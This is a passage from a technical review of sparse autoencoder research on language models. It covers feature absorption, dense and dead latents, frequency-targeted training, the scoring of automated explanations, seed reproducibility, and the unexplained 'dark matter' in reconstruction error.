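Suppose a general concept is present on 100 tokens and a specific one on 10 of them, both at strength 1. Without absorption, the latents' activations add up to 110. With complete absorption and writing directions of length 1, they add up to about 104, so an L1 penalty favours absorption. But the sum of the two latents' L2 norms across tokens rises, from $\sqrt{100}+\sqrt{10} = 13.2$ to $\sqrt{90}+\sqrt{20} = 14.0$. The factor $\rho_i^2$ strengthens this effect, because it rises from zero when the two writing directions are perpendicular to 0.5 with complete absorption.

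Jin and colleagues tested the penalty on BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with an average of 100 active per token. They compared the penalty with Matryoshka SAEs and with OrtSAE, an earlier design that directly penalises similar writing directions. The fidelity score compares the model's predictions before and after the SAE's copy of the activations replaces the originals, and a score of 1 means the predictions don't change.

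| Method | Absorption rate | Fidelity | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.9621 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.9597 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.9615 | 4.61% |
| BatchTopK with the consistency penalty | 6.6% | 0.9628 | 0.90% |

The penalty removed about two-thirds of the absorption without reducing fidelity. Jin and colleagues describe its absorption rate as the best of the four, but Matryoshka SAEs have a lower rate in the paper's results. They object that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less well, though the loss here was only 0.0024, and there was none in layer 20.

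The penalty produced more dead latents than plain BatchTopK, and doubling its strength reduced fidelity. Jin and colleagues also warn that it may suppress distinct features whose directions are similar. Features for two neighbouring London boroughs might be an example, so a penalty that protects general latents could make it harder for specific ones to form.

### The check on letter frequency

The norms in the penalty grow with how often latents fire, so the penalty might be too weak for rare features. Jin and colleagues checked this by comparing the frequency of each of the 26 letters with its absorption rate in a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.30 and not statistically significant ($p = 0.135$). The Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, was 0.40 and just significant ($p = 0.041$). Rare letters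 such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 10%.

The result gives no evidence that absorption is worse for rare letters, but it is otherwise inconclusive. With 26 data points and two tests, one $p$-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence of a trend. Jin and colleagues don't say whether the SAE in this check used the consistency penalty, so the check may not show how well the penalty works for rare features.

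The check also measures the frequency of the general concept, whereas the saving from absorption depends on the frequency of the specific one. Two equally common letters could have different absorption rates if a few very common words account for most of one letter's frequency and thousands of rare words account for the other's. A test of the prediction would compare words within a single letter. Among S words that have their own latents, the S latent should fail to fire more often on common words than on rare ones.

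## What dense, ultra-rare and dead latents represent

Absorption makes a general latent fire less often than its concept occurs. For the densest and rarest latents, firing frequency can be an even poorer guide to how common a concept is. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found a latent for the first token of a passage in every dictionary whose densest latents they examined. Their passages were 64 tokens long, so only about 1.6% of tokens came first, yet the latent fired on about 30% of tokens. Its activation was usually between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token and much lower elsewhere. Gao and colleagues could find no meaning in the weak activations and suspect that they are interference. Counting only strong activations would bring the latent's firing frequency much closer to the frequency of its concept.

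### Retraining without the dense directions

Dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, could be a by-product of SAE training or reflect information that the model carries on most tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests this in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers zeroed out the part of every activation vector that lay in the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents, then trained a new SAE on the rest. As a control, they did the same with the subspace of an equal number of latents that weren't dense. With both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents, which levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

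The experiment ties dense latents to particular directions in the activations, because new ones should have formed in the remaining activations if the training procedure alone were responsible. The model might not use those directions for anything, though. The control is imperfect because latents that rarely fire probably account for less of the activations' variance, so removing their subspace was a milder change. A stricter control would remove the same amount of variance.

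The number of latents active per token, $k$, also affects how many latents are dense. In SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that dense latents began to fill the dictionary at around $k = 256$ and were especially common at $k = 512$. With that many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on nearly every token.

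### Opposed pairs

Dense latents tend to form pairs that point in opposite directions. If $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the detecting and writing directions of latent $i$, its antipodality score in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* is

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j).$$

For two opposite latents, both cosines are near −1, so the product is near 1. Two almost identical latents would also score near 1, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend was the same in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and with both TopK and JumpReLU.

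An SAE needs such a pair to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a latent's value can't fall below zero. If the quantity is $t$, one latent supplies $\max(t, 0)$ and the other $\max(-t, 0)$, and each can fire on up to about half of all tokens. Their firing frequencies depend on how often $t$ is far enough from zero in each direction. A quantity such as the distance from the start of a sentence has a value on every token, so the latents' firing frequencies don't measure how often it occurs.

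Gao and colleagues suggest another explanation for some pairs. In their GPT-2 dictionaries, the first-token latent always seemed to have an opposite, as did a latent that fired on about 20% of tokens and responded most strongly to repetitive text, such as lists of dates. The less dense latent in each pair never seemed interpretable. They conjecture that it results from an optimisation failure and only cancels spurious activations of the denser one.

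The two latents must fire on the same token if one cancels the other's spurious activation, but they fire on different tokens if they represent a signed quantity. Gao and colleagues report only that the writing directions were opposite. If the detecting directions are also exactly opposite, and the two latents' offsets add up to zero or less, the latents can never fire together. Pairs with a score near 1 are therefore more likely to represent signed quantities. Counting how often the two latents in each pair fire together would test this.

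### Six classes of dense latent

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* sorts the dense latents of Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automatic test for each.

| Class | What the latents track | Measured example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Across 5,000 texts, activity along the latent's direction had a rank correlation with distance stronger than 0.4 |
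| Context-binding | A main idea that differs from text to text | For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes caused by steering went the intended way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next-token scores | These made up 40% of the dense latents in layer 25 |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | A latent for R fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most begin with R |
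| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | In early layers, this predicted firing with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | One opposed pair had a cosine similarity above 0.75 with this direction |

Few of these properties resemble the cities and vegetables in the completeness study. One latent in layer 5, for example, tracked position within a paragraph and did not change when the researchers added line breaks for formatting. The latent for R fired far more often than English words begin with R, perhaps because it fires whenever a word beginning with R could plausibly come next. The same layer had latents for longer beginnings, such as "br", which fired on only about 0.6% of tokens.

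Nullspace latents can affect how certain the model's predictions are without favouring any particular token. Before Gemma scores the possible next tokens, it divides the activation vector by a measure of the vector's size. A large component in a direction that barely affects the scores makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks the other components more. This brings the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. Removing one pair of nullspace latents made predictions more certain, as this mechanism implies, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the divisor fixed. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on certainty.

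Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are most common before layer 10, context-binding latents in the middle layers, and alphabet latents in the final layer. The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents, and the researchers suspect that some of the others are noisy sums of sparse features. Even the classified latents may mix features, because features that are active together on most tokens can be combined in many ways without making the reconstruction worse. For instance, latents that track the distance from the last full stop usually also track the distance from the last line break.

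### Steering context-binding latents

Context-binding latents may have no fixed meaning. One opposed pair of latents in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

To test whether such pairs affect what the model writes, the researchers gave Gemma passages of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent had fired. They had the model continue each passage once normally and once with each latent's direction added. Before adding a direction, they removed the activation's existing component along the pair's directions. They then added the direction at twice the strength of the latent's earlier activation in that passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases or the second's, or whether it was unclear.

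The researchers counted how often steering changed the verdict and what share of these changes went the intended way. If steering had no effect, about half should go the intended way through random variation between continuations. In addition to the pair in the table, a pair in layer 12 reached 76.5%.

They then repeated the judgement with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. For the 11 best-performing pairs, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. The latents thus seem to steer the model towards ideas from the current passage rather than a fixed topic. However, the researchers can't rule out an abstract property that nobody has described, and these figures cover only the pairs that responded best to steering. If the binding interpretation is right, no single concept's corpus frequency could explain how often such a latent fires.

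### The ultra-rare cluster

In one dictionary from Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study of a one-layer model, 7% of the latents formed a separate ultra-rare cluster and another 4% were dead. The ultra-rare cluster was much larger in a replication on a one-layer model with 2,048 MLP neurons. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and none were completely dead.

The ultra-rare latents in this cluster probably didn't represent different rare concepts, because 97.5% of their detecting directions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average. A single input made 95% of them fire, and they had no recognisable meaning. Removing them lowered the dictionary's reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

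The origin of the shared direction is unclear. A second SAE, trained from a different random seed, had a cluster with almost the same direction, which suggests the direction reflects something in the language model. But the latents' decoder directions were scattered, so latents that detected the same thing added unrelated vectors to the reconstruction. Forcing the SAE's weights to be perpendicular to the shared direction led to another cluster around a new direction.

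One hypothesis is that these latents were dying. The sparsity penalty makes a useless latent fire less and less, so its frequency would depend on how long training had lasted. In the replication, however, the cluster's firing frequencies began to rise after about 1.6 billion tokens. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the training code had been resetting the rarest latents every 120 million tokens.

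Not every SAE has such a cluster. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithms of the firing frequencies had a single peak and roughly followed a bell curve. They trained on the residual stream instead of MLP neurons and gave extra updates to latents that had stopped firing, and either choice might explain the difference. Researchers can distinguish a latent for a rare concept from a member of such a cluster by checking whether many other latents share its detecting direction and fire on the same inputs.

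### Why latents die

A latent that never fires adds nothing to the reconstruction, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss. Training therefore doesn't update it, and it tends to stay dead. A latent can die because an L1 penalty pushes its activations to zero on every token or, under TopK, because other latents outrank it on every token.

Latents for rare concepts are especially vulnerable to dying because they receive few updates. Gao and colleagues trained on batches of 131,072 tokens, so a latent for a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would be active in only about one batch in 76. Between those batches, changes to the rest of the SAE could leave the latent too weak to fire the next time its concept appears.

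Latents died much more often in the larger Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 22 million dead latents, or 65% of its total, compared with about 21,000 in their smallest. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died in a GPT-2 Small dictionary of 2 million when they took no steps to prevent it.

One remedy for dead latents is resampling, which gives them new starting weights at intervals during training. Gao and colleagues resampled four times when they trained ReLU SAEs for comparison with TopK, and few latents were dead at the end. But a latent that fires isn't necessarily useful, and the replication with the large ultra-rare cluster also used resampling.

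For their TopK SAEs, Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss instead. They counted a latent as dead once it had gone about 10 million tokens without firing. For each activation vector $x$, they took the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and used the dead latents with the highest values, typically 512 of them, to produce an approximation $\hat{e}$ of that error. The full loss was

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2.$$

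The added term pushes dead latents towards whatever the rest of the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and it increased training compute by only about 10%. The researchers also started each latent's detecting direction parallel to its writing direction. These two measures produced most of the reduction in dead latents, and only 7% of the 16 million latents in their GPT-4 dictionary were dead.

Reviving dead latents makes more of the dictionary available, but the revived latents won't necessarily represent rare concepts. The auxiliary loss is also an average over tokens, so a revived latent may reduce it more by representing a common concept in finer detail than by representing a rare one.

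### Alive latents and the frequency threshold

A dead latent can't represent a concept, so any rule relating dictionary size to concept frequency has to count only alive latents. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary had about 15 million alive latents. Claude's largest dictionary had 12 million, although it had twice as many latents in total.

In Claude's dictionaries, the threshold frequency falls with an exponent of about 1 against the number of alive latents. Against the total number, which grew 32-fold while the alive latents grew 11-fold, the exponent would be

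$$\frac{\ln 11}{\ln 32} \approx 0.7.$$

A researcher who used total size could mistake the effect of dead latents for a shallower distribution of concept frequencies.

The number of alive latents can still be higher than the number available for concepts. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would fire about 100 times in the 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used to identify dead latents, so most of an ultra-rare cluster could count as alive. If the cluster made up 60% of the alive latents, only 40% would be available for concepts, and a threshold based on the full count would be 2.5 times too low. Dense latents have little effect on the count. For example, a dictionary of 16,384 latents for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B had about 105 dense ones.

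### Group Bias Adaptation

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Group Bias Adaptation, which controls how often each latent fires instead of reviving latents after they die. The method divides the latents into groups of equal size and gives each group a target firing frequency. By default there are 10 groups, with targets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10% of tokens down to 0.1%. This is meant to produce latents suited to both common and rare features.

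The method adjusts each latent's offset, the number that the encoder adds before determining whether the latent fires. Ordinary training updates the other weights, while a separate procedure updates the offsets every 50 steps based on how often each latent has fired recently. If a latent fires more often than its group's target, the procedure lowers the offset by a fraction of the latent's highest recent value. If it fires on fewer than one token in a million, the procedure raises the offset by a fraction of the group's average highest value. Offsets have to stay between −1 and 0, so a latent for a very common feature can still exceed its target.

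The target is closer to an upper limit, since the procedure does not adjust a latent whose firing rate is between one in a million and the target. Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model, with about 66,000 latents. If every latent had fired at its target rate, about 1,600 would have been active on the average token. But the method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK at similar sparsity, and the TopK SAE with comparable error used $k = 300$ active latents per token, so most latents probably fired well below their targets.

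The lowest default target, one token in 1,000, is still high compared with the frequency of a rare concept. It is about 66 times $1/N$ for a dictionary of this size. A latent for a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would satisfy every group's limits, so no group is reserved for such concepts. Chen and colleagues argue from theory and simulations that features mostly go to latents whose targets are close to the features' own frequencies. They couldn't check this on Qwen, because the true features and their frequencies are unknown.

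### What the recovery guarantee assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their method recovers every feature, meaning that for each feature, at least one latent ends up pointing in almost exactly the same direction. The proof uses a single group with a fixed offset and makes the SAE's output so small that the latents don't influence one another during training. It also assumes that the features have random directions and that only a small, fixed number are present on each token.

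The proof also requires that features rarely occur together. With $n$ features, the share of one feature's occurrences that also contain any particular other feature must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1% for a million features. In a simulation with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as the share approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%. Real concepts often occur together more than this, as the London boroughs show.

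The theorem's conditions also imply a very large dictionary, with at least roughly $n^{1.5}$ latents for $n$ features, or a billion latents for a million features. Much smaller dictionaries were enough in simulations that let the latents interact. Once one latent has learned a feature, that feature no longer contributes to the reconstruction error, so other latents are less likely to learn it too.

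The most restrictive condition here is that all features must have similar frequencies. The most common feature can be more frequent than the rarest by at most a factor that grows like a power of $\log n$. Under Zipf's law, the most common of a million features would be a million times as frequent as the rarest. Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem allows such unequal frequencies but guarantees recovery only for the most common features.

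## Whether rarely firing latents can be explained and reproduced

If a larger dictionary adds rare concepts, people should be able to describe what its rare latents mean, and SAEs trained from different random weights should also learn them. Latents that reflect accidents of training should fail at least one of these tests. But rare latents are harder to test than common ones because they fire on few examples.

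### How a language model explains a latent

A dictionary can have millions of latents, so researchers have language models describe them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this. They ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public text collection, through a language model and its SAE, and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens where it had fired, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description of the pattern. A language model then used the description to predict the latent's activity on test passages, and the accuracy of these predictions is the explanation score.

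The scoring model can make several kinds of prediction:

- In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.
- In detection, it reads whole passages and picks out those on which the latent fires.
- In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

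Paulo and colleagues ran detection and fuzzing on 100 passages where the latent fired, spread evenly over ten levels of activation strength, and 100 where it didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. Both methods cost less than a fifth as much as simulation. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with human ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Different scoring methods can give the same description very different scores. One latent in Gemma 2 9B fired on linking verbs such as "is". Its description scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it identified the right tokens, but only 0.43 on detection because it was vague about the surrounding text.

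### Ten examples in 10 million tokens

A latent that fires once per million tokens fires about ten times in a sample of 10 million. The pipeline uses 40 passages for the description and 100 for the score, so collecting them for this latent would take a sample of about 140 million tokens. If a researcher used five of the ten passages for the description and five for the test, the result would be very uncertain, because a description that fits only 55% of the latent's firings has a 5% chance of fitting all five test passages.

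Many latents fire too rarely to provide many examples. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of latents per layer fired at most 200 times in the sample, and 15% never fired. In a dictionary of 16,000, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times. Some of these latents seemed rare only because of the sample. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, 5% of the larger dictionary's latents never fired. With 256-token passages from the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never fired.

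In one test, Paulo and colleagues excluded latents that fired on fewer than 200 of the 10 million tokens, or 20 per million. If the $1/N$ threshold from Claude's dictionaries also applied to this one, a concept would need to occur about eight times per million tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent. The cut-off would therefore exclude latents for concepts near the threshold, which matter most for the view that dictionaries add concepts in order of frequency.

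Other scoring methods also exclude some latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the procedure of SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. This procedure sets aside each latent's strongest activations and discards the latent if no other activations remain to sample. A latent that fires only a few times in the sample is unlikely to receive a score, so a dictionary's average score mostly describes its more active latents.

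### The base-rate problem

Even with plenty of examples, a description can score high on a balanced test and still be nearly useless on ordinary text. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 10,000, and its description fits all of those tokens but also 1% of the rest.

| Test | Correct matches | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens where it fires, 100 where it doesn't | 100 | 1 | 99% |
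| A million tokens of running text | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |

In general, for a latent with firing frequency $p$ and a description with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, precision in running text is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

With perfect recall, precision reaches 50% only if the false-positive rate is about as low as the firing frequency, which here is one in 10,000. A test with 100 negative examples can't measure a rate that low. Even if the true rate is 1%, the test has a 37% chance of producing no false positives.

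Detection reduces the problem of low precision because it classifies whole passages instead of single tokens. If a latent fires once per 10,000 tokens and its firings are spread out, about one 32-token passage in 313 contains a firing, and a false-positive rate of 1% gives a precision of 24%. At the same false-positive rate, precision is only 0.3% for a latent that fires once per million tokens.

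Random negative examples also fail to penalise descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a latent fires only on mentions of turnips, which occur once per million tokens, and its description is "root vegetables", which are mentioned 20 times per million. The description is right for only one mention in 20. But 100 random passages of 32 tokens have only a 6% chance of mentioning any other root vegetable, so the test will usually miss the error. Paulo and colleagues suggest choosing negative examples from text that activates latents with similar writing directions. They cite work in which many descriptions couldn't distinguish between such latents.

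*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examines which measures of explanation quality penalise descriptions that are too broad. For concepts present on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall penalised them. For rare concepts, balanced accuracy and AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks examples, barely changed when descriptions became too broad. F1 and a measure based on the whole precision–recall curve still penalised them. In the table's example, balanced accuracy is 99.5%, while F1 on running text is 2%.

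### Explanation scores and firing frequency

Larger dictionaries, whose latents fire less often on average, don't have lower explanation scores. Paulo and colleagues compared median scores for Gemma 2 9B, and most of their comparisons of methods used a set of more than 500 latents.

| Source of the descriptions | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Dictionary of 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
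| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

This is only weak evidence that rare latents are easy to explain. The comparison is by dictionary size, not firing frequency, and random negative examples make it easier for explanations of narrow latents to score well.

The researchers also varied how many passages they showed the describing model. With 10 passages instead of 40, the median score fell by only 0.03 on both tests. The latents stayed the same, so this result reflects the effect of having fewer examples, not the effect of rarity. It suggests that ten firings are often enough to write a reasonable description, although they are too few to test it well.

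*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) scores latents without needing descriptions of them. It uses intruder detection, in which a language model is given five passages and has to find the one on which the latent doesn't fire. The other four come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths. A rare latent with ten recorded firings has only one in each tenth, which is too few for the full test.

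*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses intruder detection to score sparse autoencoder latents for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The researchers sampled 50 latents from each of three firing-frequency bands, which together covered the 20th to 60th percentiles. Of the 141 latents that passed a screen, 61 scored significantly above chance. An earlier comparison had used a higher-frequency band, where almost no latents had a clear meaning.

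In this protein model, the more frequent latents were harder to interpret. That counts against a general rule that rarer latents have less meaning, but the sample left out the rarest fifth of latents, and language models may differ from protein models.

### Whether latents fire on similar text

A latent can have a clear description and still fail to fire on much of the text that fits it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*) had a language model write new text similar in meaning to a latent's activating passages, then checked whether the latent fired. Many interpretable latents often failed to fire, even though human raters confirmed that the new text resembled the original passages. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven SAE variants. Rarity could be the cause, but absorption also increases with dictionary size and would lower sensitivity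 too.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) compares rare, medium and common latents on passages reworded without a change in meaning. In TopK SAEs, rare latents dropped out of the $k$ active latents more easily, because their activations tended to exceed the cutoff by smaller margins. This disadvantage affects how rare latents behave as well as how precisely researchers can measure them. The study does not establish whether the latents that drop out represent concepts people would recognise.

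### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Reproducibility is a separate test, because a latent can fit a description and still be an accident of the SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

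They paired the latents one to one to maximize average similarity, once comparing detecting directions and once comparing writing directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Across nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of each dictionary's latents appeared in none of the others. The nine together therefore contained more than 100,000 distinct latents, although each could hold only 32,768.

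This is hard to reconcile with a strict order of frequency. If an SAE gave latents to the most common concepts, two runs would learn the same concepts except near the frequency cutoff. But the matching compares directions, so two SAEs could cover the same common concepts, divide them up differently, and have many unmatched latents. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, which fits either explanation. The overlap between Peng and colleagues' text-embedding SAEs also fell with size, from a high of 92% at 512 latents, although the largest SAEs also had more active latents.

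Firing frequency had a mixed relationship with reproducibility. The latents that fired most often appeared in all nine of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, and the rarest appeared in only one. Yet many unshared latents fired more often than those shared by all nine, and overall, firing frequency seemed to fall as similarity rose.

Latents found in more dictionaries had higher detection scores on average, but some unshared latents also scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, so that SAE may have had no latent for this narrow, easily described concept. Another of its latents could still have covered the concept as part of something broader.

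### Reproducibility across the frequency range

*Position* reports a clearer relationship between frequency and reproducibility. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds. They paired latents across runs by their writing directions and grouped the pairs by firing frequency. The last column below shows each frequency multiplied by the number of training tokens.

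| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Mean similarity | Firings in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 50–1,200 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 1,200–27,000 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 27,000–600,000 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 600,000–13 million |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 13–296 million |

The rarest latents also had the fewest training examples, so the table can't be used to separate the effect of rarity from the effect of having little data. The way the pairs were grouped may also explain part of the trend. The researchers classify each pair by the lower of its two firing frequencies, so a pair made up of a common latent and an unrelated rare one counts as a rare pair with low similarity.

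When SAEs with 80 latents were trained on artificial data with 800 equally frequent features, the mean similarity between runs was only 0.60. A shortage of latents can therefore make latents hard to reproduce even when no feature is rarer than the others.

The researchers then divided the 800 features into ten groups whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. The number of latents a group received was roughly proportional to its frequency to the power 1.34. By this formula, the most common group received about 36 of the 80 latents, while the rarest, a tenth as common, received about two. The SAEs also recovered features from common groups more accurately. Relative rarity matters in itself here, because common groups take up most of the dictionary. In a test with 160 latents for 80 features, the SAEs recovered the features well, but similarity between runs was only 0.77 because several latents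 could match the same feature.

The studies disagree about which SAE designs are most reproducible. *Position* reports a mean similarity of 0.82 for TopK on Pythia-160M and 0.47 for SAEs with an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found that L1 SAEs had more latents in common than TopK SAEs. Dead latents may explain some of the difference, because they lower the average similarity in *Position*, whose L1 SAEs had more of them.

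### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

It is hard to tell from only a few seeds how often a particular latent would reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar writing direction, again using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

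Unstable latents fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. But 0.18% is far from rare. Over the billion tokens of SAE training text, a latent firing at that rate would have fired 1.8 million times, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain most of this instability. The unstable share also levelled off at about 8% with much more training text. The finding is weak evidence about concepts that occur once in a million tokens, because the average unstable latent fired 1,800 times as often.

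Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their machine-written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Stable latents had higher detection scores, and 4.5 times as many stable latents as unstable ones had a perfect score.

The researchers also compared removing stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones, enough to more than make up for the difference in average firing frequency. Removing the unstable latents still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions.

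However, the unstable latents weren't just noise, because those in different SAEs covered much the same region of activation space, even though each SAE divided it into different latents. Their writing directions effectively occupied 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80–81% for stable latents, and the main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE accounted well for those in another.

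Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own random directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. When 20 directions share two dimensions, many sets of latents can reconstruct the same activations. The test varied the features' arrangement but not their frequency, so the result can be explained without rarity or a lack of data. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

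Most of the stable latents disappeared when SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, but machine-written descriptions could still score highly. A good explanation score therefore isn't enough to show that a rare latent represents something the model has learned. Reproducibility is stronger evidence, but failure to reproduce a latent doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because another run may represent it with a different combination of latents.

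## Whether more or different training text recovers missing concepts

If a dictionary lacks a latent for a concept because the concept was too rare in the SAE's training text, adding text about the concept should produce the latent without a larger dictionary or a different language model. This matters more if many concepts are missing, and there may be far more missing concepts than ones found so far.

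### The dark matter conjecture

In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah conjectured that most of a model's features may be too rare for anyone to have extracted yet. He called them the dark matter of neural networks. Anthropic's largest dictionary, which he said had 13 million features, had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which streets cross. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, so he expected at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. He also suggested that a model may have features for memorised passages, which could be numerous and almost never active.

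Under the $1/N$ threshold, finding a hundred times as many features would take about 1.3 billion alive latents. Each extra concept would be extremely rare, but if 1.3 billion concepts followed Zipf's law exactly, those beyond the 13 million most common would together account for about 21% of occurrences.

Olah's essay contains no measurements, and the number of facts Claude knows is not a count of its features. A model might answer a question about a coffee shop by combining features for coffee, the neighbourhood and the words in the shop's name, without having a feature for the shop itself.

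### What remains in the reconstruction error

If missing concepts account for a fifth of occurrences, they should make up part of every SAE's reconstruction error, and that part should shrink as dictionaries grow. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies this error, also called dark matter, in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activation vectors from the Pile.

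For each SAE, they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation vector. This splits each activation into three parts:

$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + r.$$

The linear error $Bx$ is the part of the SAE's error that the matrix $B$ predicts, and the nonlinear error $r$ is the rest. For example, if an SAE always left out the same 50 perpendicular directions, $B$ would predict its error exactly. But if the error depended on which latents fired, no fixed matrix could predict all of it.

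The matrix explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and it explained less for larger dictionaries. In the middle layers, when L0 was held constant, the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the activations' variance as dictionaries grew. Nearly all of the improvement from extra latents came from reducing the linear part of the error. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat.

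Engels and colleagues infer that features the SAE hasn't yet learned are mostly in the linear error. To test this, they took an SAE with about 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were similar in size, and trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated explanation tests. The nonlinear error still affects the language model's predictions, since both kinds of error harmed them roughly in proportion to their size.

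A better choice of active latents didn't remove the nonlinear error either. The researchers kept the decoder and the number of active latents, but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination. Total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, while the nonlinear part barely changed.

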